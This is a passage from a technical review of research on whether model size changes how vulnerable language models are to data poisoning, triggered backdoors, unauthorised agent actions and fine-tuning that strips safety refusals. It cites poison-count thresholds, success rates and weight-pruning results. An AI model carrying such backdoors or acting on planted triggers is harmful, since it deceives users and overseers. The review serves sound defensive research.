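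GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. When the researchers trained it to switch to German, the ASR passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama did to learn harmful compliance, but OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its fine-tuning service to explain why.

These experiments compare the poison count with the poisoning rate but not with model size, because they use one open model and one of unknown size. Tan and colleagues ran the closest test of how size affects harmful compliance, and found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples at both 1 and 8 billion parameters. Both research groups matched each poisoned example with a refusal, which may have affected the threshold.

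If the number of poisoned examples decides whether an attack works, an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data is more likely to succeed with a larger dataset. Controlling 0.1% of the data means supplying 5 examples in a set of 5,000, which would probably be too few, but 500 in a set of 500,000, which would probably be more than enough. Developers of larger models tend to use more data, so their models could be more exposed for a reason unrelated to how well the models learn.

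### The count is not the same for every attack

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the training settings. When Souly, Rando and colleagues lowered GPT-3.5's learning rate by a factor of 16, the number needed for an ASR above 80% in the German test rose from 20 to 90. The order of the data also matters. Mixing harmless examples in with the poisoned ones had little effect, but training Llama on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 harmless ones reduced the ASR almost to zero.

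The planted behaviour makes a larger difference. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. They also trained it to add an unauthorised action when a trigger was present. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, even when those examples were almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The poisoning rate did not predict success, which supports the count as an explanation. But the threshold was 15 to 20 times as high as the one Tan and colleagues found for a one-word answer.

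Near the threshold, chance decided the result. Four runs with the same data and settings ended with ASRs from 23% to 99.7%.

The poisoning rate still affected whether the model misbehaved only on prompts with the trigger. Among successful runs with no more poisoned than clean examples, 31 of 36 models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 where poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. The German backdoor of Clarke and colleagues also needed clean data, so a triggered attack seems to require a certain number of poisoned examples, but that number isn't always enough.

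### Ten examples in a thousand

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned answers mentioned something the attacker had chosen, such as a particular country, animal, year or person. The attack used no trigger phrase. Its goal was to make the model include the mention whenever it did a certain task and behave normally on everything else. In the main test, the task was writing a poem from a title.

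The researchers tried 16 versions of the attack on each model. In the table, leakage is the share of answers to other tasks that contained the planted mention.

| Model | Mean ASR | Highest ASR | Mean leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 38.4% | 72.9% | 0.19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 35.8% | 70.8% | 0.25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.6% | 81.5% | 0.46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8% | 86.3% | 1.38% |
| Qwen-2-3B | 30.1% | 73.7% | 0.25% |
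| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1% | 80.7% | 0.18% |
| Qwen-2-14B | 52.2% | 90.5% | 0.35% |
| Qwen-2-32B | 47.6% | 91.0% | 0.18% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 33.7% | 84.9% | 0.21% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 46.5% | 91.5% | 0.16% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.9% | 57.1% | 1.33% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 32.7% | 77.5% | 0.74% |

Every model except Mistral-7B had an attack success rate (ASR) above 70% in its most vulnerable configuration. That figure overstates the attack's typical success because it is the best of 16 attempts. The mean ASR over all models and versions was 38.8%. Leakage averaged 0.47%, though it exceeded 1% in two models and reached 6.6% in the worst case.

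Sun and colleagues conclude that model size hardly matters. They sorted the models into three size groups and found a rank correlation of 0.06 between size group and ASR over three tasks. The correlation was 0.05 after they controlled for the other features of the attack, which is not statistically significant. But this analysis pools the model families, which can hide a trend within them. On the poem task, the larger Qwen models have clearly higher mean ASRs than the smaller ones, although the rise in Qwen-2 stops at 14 billion parameters. The differences within the Llama and Gemma-2 families are under 3 points, too small to be meaningful given that repeat runs with different data varied by several points.

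The design of the attack had a much larger effect. Mentioning a fixed name or word five times in each poisoned answer instead of once raised the mean ASR from 26.0% to 57.7%. With a single mention, the ASR was 33.7% when the answers were 100 words long and 11.4% when they were 1,000. The training method mattered too. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the mean ASR was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning, though the learning rates also differed.

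All these results come from attacks with ten poisoned examples, so the count cannot explain the differences between them. In a small follow-up, using 20 examples raised the ASR in seven of eight settings but also doubled the poisoning rate. *PoisonForge* is therefore evidence that size matters less than the design of an attack, but it does little to show whether the count matters more than the rate.

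### Seven tests on three small models

Li, Liu and colleagues ran several attacks on three small base models in their 2026 survey. The attacks have different goals, so the table gives the rate at which each model showed the behaviour the attack was meant to produce, or something close to it.

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a brand in any answer | 10% | 4.0% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
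| Refusing harmless requests | 10% | 27.0% | 26.6% | 24.4% |
| Changed tone on one topic | 1% | 69.5% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| Extra code on one topic | 1% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 64.5% |
| Harmful compliance, with trigger | 20 of 440 | 84% | 96% | 64% |
| Harmful compliance, without trigger | 20 of 440 | 78% | 10% | 0% |
| Unauthorised action by an agent, with trigger | 31 of 187 | 90% | 20% | 0% |

The first four rows are almost flat, and Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that there is no steady trend with size. The attack on tone did have an effect, but it made the models more positive when it was meant to make them negative. The rows also show that the number of poisoned examples is hard to interpret without knowing the target behaviour. In a training set of about 52,000 examples, roughly 520 poisoned examples changed most answers on one topic, while roughly 5,200 put the brand name into only a few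 answers.

The rows on harmful compliance are harder to interpret because the smallest model complied with 78% of harmful requests even without the trigger. The trigger added only 6 points in that model, compared with 86 in the 3-billion-parameter model and 64 in the 4-billion-parameter one. In the agent test, the smallest model was the easiest to poison, and the 31 examples that poisoned it had no effect on the largest. This contradicts the idea that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant across model sizes, though the largest model comes from a different family.

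The same survey tested an untriggered attack that uses only ten harmless examples. The attack lowered the refusal rate from 74% to 6% for the chat version of Llama-3.2-3B and from 100% to 22% for Qwen3-4B. However, two models from different families can't establish a trend with size.

### The most damaged model was neither the smallest nor the largest

In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) fine-tuned seven models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters on 54,928 cybersecurity examples, some harmless and some openly malicious. They then scored the models on ten kinds of weakness, from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). Scores fell most on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads.

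| Model | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

The only small model lost the least, and the 70-billion-parameter model lost less than Llama 3.1 8B. The two 8-billion-parameter Llama models differ by 0.23, more than the 0.17 between the smallest and largest models in the table. When models of equal size differ that much, a comparison of seven models from several families can't isolate a modest effect of size. Every model was also trained on the same data, so the results can't be used to assess the effect of the number of poisoned examples, and resistance to prompt injection is different from refusal.

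### What a high success rate can hide

An attack with more poison than it needs will succeed on every model, even if some models are much easier to poison than others. In the agent test of Li, Liu and colleagues, all five models, including two chat models, had an ASR of 100% with 156 poisoned examples and 156 clean ones. With 31 poisoned examples and the same clean ones, the ASRs ranged from 0% to 90%.

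The formula for Llama-3.1-8B shows how a high poison count could conceal a difference between models. Suppose a second model needs twice as many poisoned examples to reach any given ASR. With 100 poisoned examples in a training set of 1,000, both models would have an ASR of 86%. With 20, the ASR would be 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and 19% for the second model.

The pretraining experiments rule out a requirement that grows in proportion to the training data, but they could have missed a similar, twofold difference between model sizes. Souly, Rando and colleagues tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, so a model that needed 110 and another that needed 240 would both have failed at 100 and succeeded at 250.

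Models also learn to produce gibberish easily, and nothing in pretraining counteracts this the way safety training counteracts harmful answers. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the research, limits the finding in its summary to simple backdoors that trigger "low-stakes behaviors".

Other behaviours do show differences between model sizes. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the ASR rose with size even though all three models saw the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, so neither the count nor the rate can explain the increase. After clean training to make the models act as agents, the most effective version of the attack produced the planted text at least once in 32 tries on 13.1% of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for the one with 4 billion. Unlike the gibberish experiments, this one measured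 what remained after later training, and the researchers suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association.

The most relevant comparison for refusal is in *ToxScreen* (2026), which tested several planted behaviours across model sizes. Backdoors that switch off refusal had ASRs of 72% to 82% in models with 8 and 12 billion parameters but were weak in models with 4 billion or fewer. Even without the trigger, the larger models gave harmful answers to 23% to 45% of requests, so the trigger explains only part of their high ASR. Other behaviours did not follow the same pattern. Attacks that made a model misclassify text worked almost every time at 1 and 4 billion parameters but had an ASR of only 2% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models most susceptible to the refusal backdoors.

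## Why studies of model size disagree

The table lists the main comparisons of model size, grouped by which models were easier to attack.

| Study | Attack | Parameters | Measure | Held equal | Easier to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues, eight series | Fine-tuning on up to 2% poison | 1.5B–72B | Rise in graded score | Data and recipe | Larger |
| Wan and colleagues, first experiment | Mislabelled texts with a trigger | 0.77B–11B | Misclassification | Poison count | Larger |
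| Dombrowski and colleagues, Llama 3 | Fine-tuning on 1,000 safe answers | 1B–8B | Harmful compliance | Data, learning rate, steps | Larger |
| *No, of Course I Can!*, Llama | Fine-tuning on harmless requests | 1B–70B | ASR | Number of examples | Larger, up to 8B |
| Scaria and colleagues | Fine-tuning on false answers | 0.27B–4B | Imitation of the pattern | Data and share corrupted | Larger |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Pretraining on triggered poison | 0.6B–4B | ASR for a fixed text | Amount of text, poisoning rate | Larger |
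| Draganov and colleagues, Gemma-3 | Planted preferences | 4B–27B | Share of attacks with an effect | Data and recipe | Larger |
| Hossain and colleagues | Several malicious attacks | 0.6B–8B | Graded score | Search over 40 recipes per model | Larger, slightly |
| Bowen and colleagues, Gemma-2 | Fine-tuning on up to 2% poison | 2B–27B | Rise in graded score | Data and recipe | Smaller |
| Cao and colleagues, Qwen3 | Fine-tuning on harmless data | 8B–32B | Harmful compliance | Data and recipe | Smaller |
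| Yi and colleagues | Prompts alone | Under 4B against 7B–8B | Harmful answers | Prompts | Smaller, slightly |
| Tan and colleagues | Triggered one-word answers | 1B and 8B | ASR with trigger | Poison counts, learning rate | Neither |
| Souly, Rando and colleagues | Pretraining on triggered gibberish | 0.6B–13B | Perplexity | Poison count | Neither |
| *PoisonForge* | Planted mentions | 2B–32B | Answers with the mention | Data and recipe | Neither |
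| Wang, He and colleagues | Prompts alone | 0.135B–5B | ASR | Prompts | Neither |

Bowen and colleagues used the same data, recipe and measure for Gemma-2 as for their other series, so only the models or chance can explain why Gemma-2 showed the opposite trend. Most of the other disagreements involve several differences at once, including the range of model sizes. The smallest Qwen3 model that Cao and colleagues tested has 8 billion parameters, as does the largest Llama model that Dombrowski and colleagues tested. Both trends could be real if models become easier to attack up to about 8 billion parameters and harder to attack beyond that. But *No, of Course I Can!* offers little support for the idea that models become harder to attack above 8 billion, since its ASR for Llama models was 56% at 8 billion parameters and 53% at 70 billion.

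### The measure can reverse the result

In this invented example, a small and a large model go through the same fine-tuning. Afterwards, 40% of the small model's harmful answers are good enough to use, compared with 90% of the large model's.

| | Small model | Large model | Looks easier to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance before | 20% | 2% | – |
| Harmful compliance after | 60% | 50% | Small |
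| Rise in compliance | 40 points | 48 points | Large |
| Share of refusals removed | 50% | 49% | Neither |
| Usable harmful answers after | 24% | 45% | Large |

Comparing the same two models can therefore support any of the three positions on size. The right measure depends on the purpose. A company choosing a model for a phone app needs to know how often the fine-tuned model will comply. The share of refusals removed is a better guide to how firmly safety training holds, and the number of usable answers matters most for estimating the danger from misuse.

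Surveys of prompt attacks mostly report final compliance, which makes a small model with weak safety training look unsafe. Bowen and colleagues measure the rise in a score that also rewards quality, and in the example both choices make the large model look worse. The choice of measure can't explain every disagreement, though. The three Qwen3 models started with almost the same compliance, so they rank in the same order by final compliance, by the rise and by the share of refusals removed.

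Quality has a strong influence on the other two scores that Bowen and colleagues use. For political bias, a judge model rates how favourable an answer is to the politician, how specific it is and how persuasive it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is proportional to

$$(3-\text{favourable})\times(\text{specific}+\text{persuasive})$$

Two equally hostile answers, both with the lowest rating for favourability, can score very differently. An answer rated 2 for both specificity and persuasiveness scores 0.4, while one rated 5 for both scores 1.0.

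The formula for flawed code may cause a worse problem. It multiplies a term for the security flaw, which is positive if the code has the flaw and negative if not, by the code's quality rating minus 3. Quality is also rated from 1 to 5, so very poor code with the flaw would get −1, the same score as excellent code without it. The paper describes a score of 0 as a useless response, so the formula may contain a misprint. If the researchers used the formula as printed, it would have distorted the results most for models that write bad code, which are likely to be the small ones.

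### The same recipe can suit one size better than another

Bowen and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, Tan and colleagues and the *PoisonForge* researchers each used a single learning rate for all the open models in their main comparisons. This seems fair, but the same rate can be too low for one model and too high for another. In the simplest case, training adjusts one weight, and each step multiplies the weight's distance *e* from its best value by a constant factor:

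$$e_{t+1} = (1-\eta h)\,e_t$$

Here *η* is the learning rate and *h* is the curvature, which measures how sharply the error rises as the weight moves away from its best value. When *η* is 0.1 and *h* is 1, 12% of the weight's original distance from its best value remains after 20 steps, so the model is undertrained. If *h* is 10 instead, with *η* still 0.1, a single step removes the whole distance. If *h* is 21, every step overshoots, and after 20 steps the distance is almost seven times what it was at the start.

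This example shows why a difference between two model sizes at one learning rate may disappear or reverse at another. We can't use it to predict which size will do better under a given recipe, because a real model has billions of weights and many different curvatures. Hossain and colleagues dealt with the learning-rate problem best, by tuning the settings separately for each model. Their smallest and largest Qwen3 base models then refused almost equally often.

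A fixed LoRA rank also adds relatively fewer trained parameters to a larger model, because larger models generally have wider matrices. At rank 16, the added matrices hold 1.6% as many numbers as a square matrix of width 2,048, but only 0.4% as many as one of width 8,192. Bowen and colleagues expect full fine-tuning to give similar results to theirs, partly because they think LoRA keeps the relative number of trained parameters about the same across models. That assumption is hard to reconcile with their default rank of 16.

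Other settings can change which model looks most vulnerable. *PoisonForge* normally trained models to predict only the answers in the training data. A side experiment also trained them to predict the prompts, which spreads the training signal over unpoisoned text. The table gives the mean ASR.

| Model | Trained on answers only | Trained on prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.5% | 26.3% |
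| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1% | 4.4% |

Gemma-2-9B went from the least vulnerable of the three models to the most vulnerable. It was also the most vulnerable under full fine-tuning, with an ASR of 9.0%, compared with 2.9% for Llama and 2.1% for Qwen. The three models are similar in size, so size explains little of these changes in ranking, but the ranking of a small model and a large one could change in the same way.

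Even the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning has no consistent effect. In *PoisonForge*, full fine-tuning almost eliminated the planted mentions. When Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on instruction-style data, harmful compliance was 34% to 59% with LoRA and 54% to 84% with full fine-tuning. Both studies used a learning rate ten times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, so that ratio can't explain why their results differ. The targeted behaviour may matter, since the *PoisonForge* attack has to teach the model to make the planted mentions from ten examples, while the other attack only has to weaken the model's existing refusals.

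### More training and more poison

The length of training can determine whether a study detects an effect of model size. After one epoch, Bowen and colleagues found slopes for this effect of 0.037 for harmful answers, 0.021 for political bias and 0.017 for flawed code, and only the slope for harmful answers was statistically significant. By the fifth epoch, the slopes for harmful answers and political bias had nearly doubled, and both were significant.

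The size trend also depended on the poisoning rate. For harmful answers, the trend after one epoch was clearly weaker at lower rates. The fitted interaction implies that the slope was about 0.10 steeper at 2% poison than at 0.5%. That difference is larger than the average slope, so a study limited to one epoch and 0.5% poison might have found no size effect, or a slight one in the opposite direction. From the second epoch on, the dependence on the poisoning rate was no longer significant. For political bias, the early pattern was similar, but from the third epoch on the size trend was stronger at lower rates.

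When larger models train on more text, as they usually do in pretraining, researchers also have to choose whether to keep the number of poisoned examples or the poisoning rate equal. Fine-tuning comparisons usually give every model the same training set, which keeps both equal. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* fixed the number and found no effect of size. With a fixed rate, the largest model would have trained on more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest, and larger models might well have looked easier to poison.

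The same training data may also be less familiar to one model than to another. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions from Dolly and Alpaca, once with the original answers and once with answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers damaged safety far less. If the harm depends on how much the answers differ from what a model would have written, the same public dataset could harm models of some sizes less than others. The experiment covered only one model size, so it can't show whether this happens.

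### Models in a family differ in more than size

The regression that Bowen and colleagues used controls for anything that all the sizes in a series share, but not for differences in how those sizes were trained. If size had no effect in Gemma-2, but something about the training of the 2-billion-parameter model raised its learned score by 0.15, a line fitted to the three sizes would have a slope of −0.060. The corrected slope for harmful answers was −0.063, so one unusual small model would be enough to produce the apparent trend. Distillation could be responsible, as it could for the Qwen3 result.

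Subtracting a model's score before fine-tuning doesn't correct for differences in safety training. Two models can both refuse 98% of harmful requests at first, even though one had much more safety training and would keep refusing after more fine-tuning. Developers rarely publish enough about their safety data to check whether models of different sizes in a family were trained on equal amounts of it.

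Some studies also compare models from different releases. Tan and colleagues compared Llama-3.2-1B with Llama-3.1-8B, and most other comparisons of small and large Llama models also mix releases. The mixture-of-experts Qwen3 model that Cao and colleagues tested is a July 2025 update, so comparing it with the original Qwen3 models can't separate the effects of design from those of later training.

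The test requests can also differ. Tan and colleagues kept only requests that a model had answered safely at first, so each size had its own test set. If the 1-billion-parameter model had weaker safety training, it would have answered more requests unsafely at first, and removing those would have left it with an easier test. The similar results at the two sizes could therefore hide a weakness in the smaller model.

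The pretraining studies avoided most of these problems by training every size from scratch with the same recipe. But their models had not had the safety training that released chat models get, so the results provide little evidence about refusal.

### How much a repeated run can differ

A difference between two model sizes is weak evidence that size matters if retraining the same model could produce a difference as large. Cao and colleagues trained each model three times on each dataset, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices in a training run. The table shows harmful compliance after training on Code-Alpaca, and its last column gives the average over all nine runs on instruction-style data.

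| Model | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average of nine runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 28.1% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.2% | 35.8% | 10.1% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 17.1% |

The 14-billion-parameter model would have looked the most vulnerable of the three if only seed 1 had been run, and the least vulnerable if only one of the other seeds had been run. The difference between the smallest and largest models is more reliable. On instruction-style data, even the least damaged 8-billion-parameter run, at 23.3%, was worse than the most damaged 32-billion-parameter run, at 21.9%. Chance variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain that gap, but distillation still could.

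Across all the models and datasets, results from the three seeds typically differed by about 5 points from lowest to highest. If the variation follows a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 3 points. Two equally vulnerable models, each trained once, would then differ by more than 8 points about one time in twenty.

Fraser and colleagues measured this kind of variation more directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, with five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. Including the runs on self-written answers, they tested 150 fine-tuned checkpoints on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. They call both models instruction-tuned, but the paper's links point to the base versions, so the scores may not measure a loss of refusal. The scores are still useful for judging how much results vary.

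After four epochs of fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed, which was the widest spread the researchers highlight. Scores also varied without retraining, because a model can refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. When the researchers tested the same model five times, its scores varied more after fine-tuning than before.

Many of the reported size effects are no larger than this 9-point spread. The trend found by Bowen and colleagues predicts a gap of 0.06, or 6 points on a 100-point scale, between models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In *No, of Course I Can!*, the three Gemma-2 models were within 7 points of one another. By contrast, the Llama results of Dombrowski and colleagues rose from 26% to 86% between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Random seeds are very unlikely to explain a 60-point gap, but the different releases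 might explain part of it.

*PoisonForge* also found that some results depend heavily on the sample of training data. Across three samples, the typical variation was about 5 points, but one version of the attack on Gemma-2-9B had a mean ASR of 63.7% with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. With only ten poisoned examples in a training set, a few unusual ones can change the ASR a lot.

### Small test sets and random answers

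The number of test requests sets another limit on precision. If a model gives harmful answers to a share *p* of all possible requests, the standard error of an estimate from *n* randomly chosen ones is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a 50% rate is 7.1 percentage points with 50 requests, the number Bowen and colleagues used for harmful answers, and 2.4 points with the 440 that Fraser and colleagues used. The error in a comparison is smaller when both models receive the same requests, because an unusually easy set of requests affects both models' results.

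Tan and colleagues used 100 requests per test. If two models both have a true ASR of 80% and each is tested on a separate set of 100 requests, the difference between their measured rates has a standard error of 5.7 points. A single pair of tests could therefore miss a true difference of 10 points. The researchers repeated each setting three times and tried many poison counts, which makes a large difference between the two sizes unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

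Results also depend on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token; at zero, it always picks the most probable one. Fraser and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harm score of the Llama models at every stage but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Testing at 0.7 would therefore make the 1-billion-parameter Llama model look slightly worse relative to the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, though they differ in family as well as size. In *PoisonForge*, switching from random to fixed choices lowered the mean ASR of three 7- to 9-billion-parameter models only from 38.9% to 38.4%.

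### Judges and incoherent answers

Fraser and colleagues used one judge model, so their results can't show how much the choice of judge matters. In earlier tests, that judge's agreement with human ratings had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Cao and colleagues compared two judges from different model families. The judges agreed on 98.7% of answers from the seven main models and their LoRA versions, and their estimates for the Qwen3 size series differed by at most 2.5 points. That difference is too small to reverse the main result, but both judges could have made the same mistakes, and no human checked these answers.

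Agreement between the judges fell to 93.3% for fully fine-tuned models, whose answers were less fluent. For one of them, the judges' estimates of harmful compliance were 79.9% and 73.3%. Such disagreement could matter more for small models, because fine-tuning may leave some of them producing repetitive or incoherent text. A search for refusal phrases counts this text as compliance, while a judge that looks for useful harmful content counts it as safe, so the model looks easier to break under the first method than the second. Cao and colleagues avoided some of this confusion by giving incoherent answers their own label, although those answers still don't count towards harmful compliance.

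A coherent answer that counts as compliance may still do little harm. Fraser and colleagues trained their two models on Dolly, then asked each for insults to use against a relative. The Llama model replied with a mild remark about the economy, while the Mistral model produced a list of abuse. The judge marked both replies as compliance, but a separate program that rates offensive language from 0 to 1 scored the Llama reply 0.04 and the Mistral reply 0.90.

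## Proposed reasons why capacity matters

Differences in training and measurement may explain much of the disagreement, but researchers have also suggested ways size itself could matter. Some would make small models more vulnerable, and others would make large ones more vulnerable. Most come from papers that tested something else, so the evidence for them is largely indirect.

### Overlap between refusal and other abilities

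Fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusal because refusal and ordinary abilities depend on the same parts of a model. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for this overlap in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and treated the main directions of the difference as the most likely place to find safety behavior. They then fine-tuned the models on either math problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of the weight change along those directions.

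That part improved mathematics more than an equally large change along random directions, and it also made the harmfully trained models more harmful. When the training data were four-fifths mathematics and one-fifth harmful answers, removing the same directions reduced both harm and accuracy. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that changes along these directions strongly affect behaviour of any kind, and they found no set of directions specific to safety.

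*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) scores the overlap between a fine-tuning update and the directions to which alignment is most sensitive. Under full fine-tuning, the score separated the more dangerous tasks from the safer ones, but it was less reliable with LoRA.

One argument for why size matters is geometric. A model represents features such as topic, language or harmfulness as directions in its hidden states. If it has more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, which interpretability researchers call superposition. Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*d*, which is 0.022 for a width of 2,048 and 0.011 for a width of 8,192. A change along one task direction would therefore disturb a given safety direction about twice as much in the narrower model.

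But a wider model may also store more features. In a model of width *d*, the squared cosines between one feature's direction and *n* others add up to about *n*/*d*, so a model that is four times as wide and stores four times as many features has the same total overlap. Overlap therefore makes small models weaker only if they store more features per dimension.

If they do, harmless fine-tuning should change their refusals more. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) give some support for this in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned two sizes each of Gemma-3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 on 1,000 harmless questions and answers, in English or one of eight other languages. After training in English, Gemma-3-1B's rate of compliance with harmful English requests rose from 30.2% to 65.5%, while the 4-billion-parameter version's rate hardly changed. In general,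 the models with 3 or 4 billion parameters changed less than those with 1 billion or fewer.

There were exceptions. After training in Portuguese, the larger Gemma model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Qwen3-0.6B's compliance with harmful requests fell from 83.2% to 69.8% after training in English, but it also complied with fewer harmless requests, so it may have become a worse model. The overall pattern fits the overlap account, but weaker safety training in the smallest models would also produce it.

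### A few critical weights

Another line of research suggests that refusal depends on a small and partly separate set of weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, estimated how much each weight *w* contributes to a behaviour with the score

$$I(w) = \left|\,w\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\right|$$

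Here ℒ is the model's error on examples of the behaviour, and the score approximates how much that error would change if the weight were set to zero. The researchers calculated one set of scores from refusals and another from ordinary instructions. They selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions.

Setting fewer than 3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's weights to zero in this way raised its harmful compliance from zero to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, down from 58%. Removing the weights that ranked highest for refusals, without excluding those needed for ordinary instructions, lowered accuracy to about 35%. Overlap and sparsity are therefore compatible, because many of the weights that matter most for refusal also serve other purposes, but a small remainder is more specific to refusal.

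Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, narrowed the set of weights further in the same model. They changed 0.19% of the weights, still about 13 million, all in the output matrices of the feed-forward blocks. This gave a harmful compliance rate of 53% and lowered general accuracy only from 52.2% to 51.6%.

Sparsity may help explain why refusal is fragile, but it doesn't by itself predict whether smaller or larger models are more vulnerable. If refusal depends on the same share of the weights at every size, size makes no difference. If it depends on a fixed number of weights, they make up a smaller share of a larger model, and an update that changes weights at random is less likely to affect them. Wei and colleagues found similar results at 7 and 13 billion parameters, and neither paper tested a small model.

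Fine-tuning also seems able to weaken safety without changing these weights. Wei and colleagues froze the weights that ranked highest for safety and then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary Alpaca examples. The table gives the model's harmful compliance after this training.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
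| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped preserve safety when the model was fine-tuned on ten examples but made little difference with a hundred, even when two-thirds of the weights were frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new ways to bypass the original safety mechanism. A larger model might have more capacity to form these bypasses, which would make it more vulnerable, but this experiment tested only one model size.

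The critical weights are also hard to identify consistently. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the selection with ten safety datasets. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the number of weights in all ten selections divided by the number in at least one was between 0.29 and 0.42, depending on how many weights they selected. After they excluded weights important for ordinary instructions, the ratio was between 0.17 and 0.24.

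These ratios may understate how consistent the selections are. If each selection contains 100 weights, of which 80 appear in all ten selections and 20 appear in no other, the ratio is 80 / (80 + 10 × 20), or 0.29. So the lowest ratio before the exclusion is compatible with selections that share as much as 80% of their weights.

The 13-billion-parameter version gave nearly the same results, with ratios of 0.28 to 0.42 before the exclusion and 0.15 to 0.24 after it. The exclusion mattered just as much as in the smaller model, although it might be expected to matter less if refusal and ordinary abilities were less entangled in larger models. But a twofold difference in size is a weak test.

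### The cost of refusal training

Small models may be more vulnerable because developers train them less thoroughly to refuse. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EASE*, argue that refusal training often lowers performance on general tasks, especially in small models, whose capacity is already limited. A developer would then stop the training earlier, so the model would refuse less often and its refusals would be easier to remove. Shi and colleagues cite the loss of performance as a reason for their own safety method, but do not measure how it varies with model size.

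An experiment by Guo and colleagues supports the later part of this chain. They gave two versions of Llama-3.1-8B different amounts of extra safety training. Both had an ASR of zero before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples raised it to 85.7% in the version with less safety training and 59.6% in the version with more. A model with less refusal training can therefore be easier to make unsafe, even if it seems equally safe before fine-tuning.

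Researchers could separately test whether refusal training reduces accuracy more in small models by training several sizes of one base model on the same refusals and comparing how much accuracy each loses. Many small models start with poor refusal rates, which is consistent with a larger loss, but developers might also skimp on safety training to save time or money.

### Refusals copied from a larger model

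Another possible cause is distillation, which Bowen and colleagues mention as an explanation for the reverse trend in Gemma-2 but did not test. A small student model might learn from its teacher's answers how a refusal usually begins, without learning the broader behaviour that lets the teacher recognise unusual harmful requests. Its refusals would look normal on standard tests but would depend on a narrow pattern that a little fine-tuning could change.

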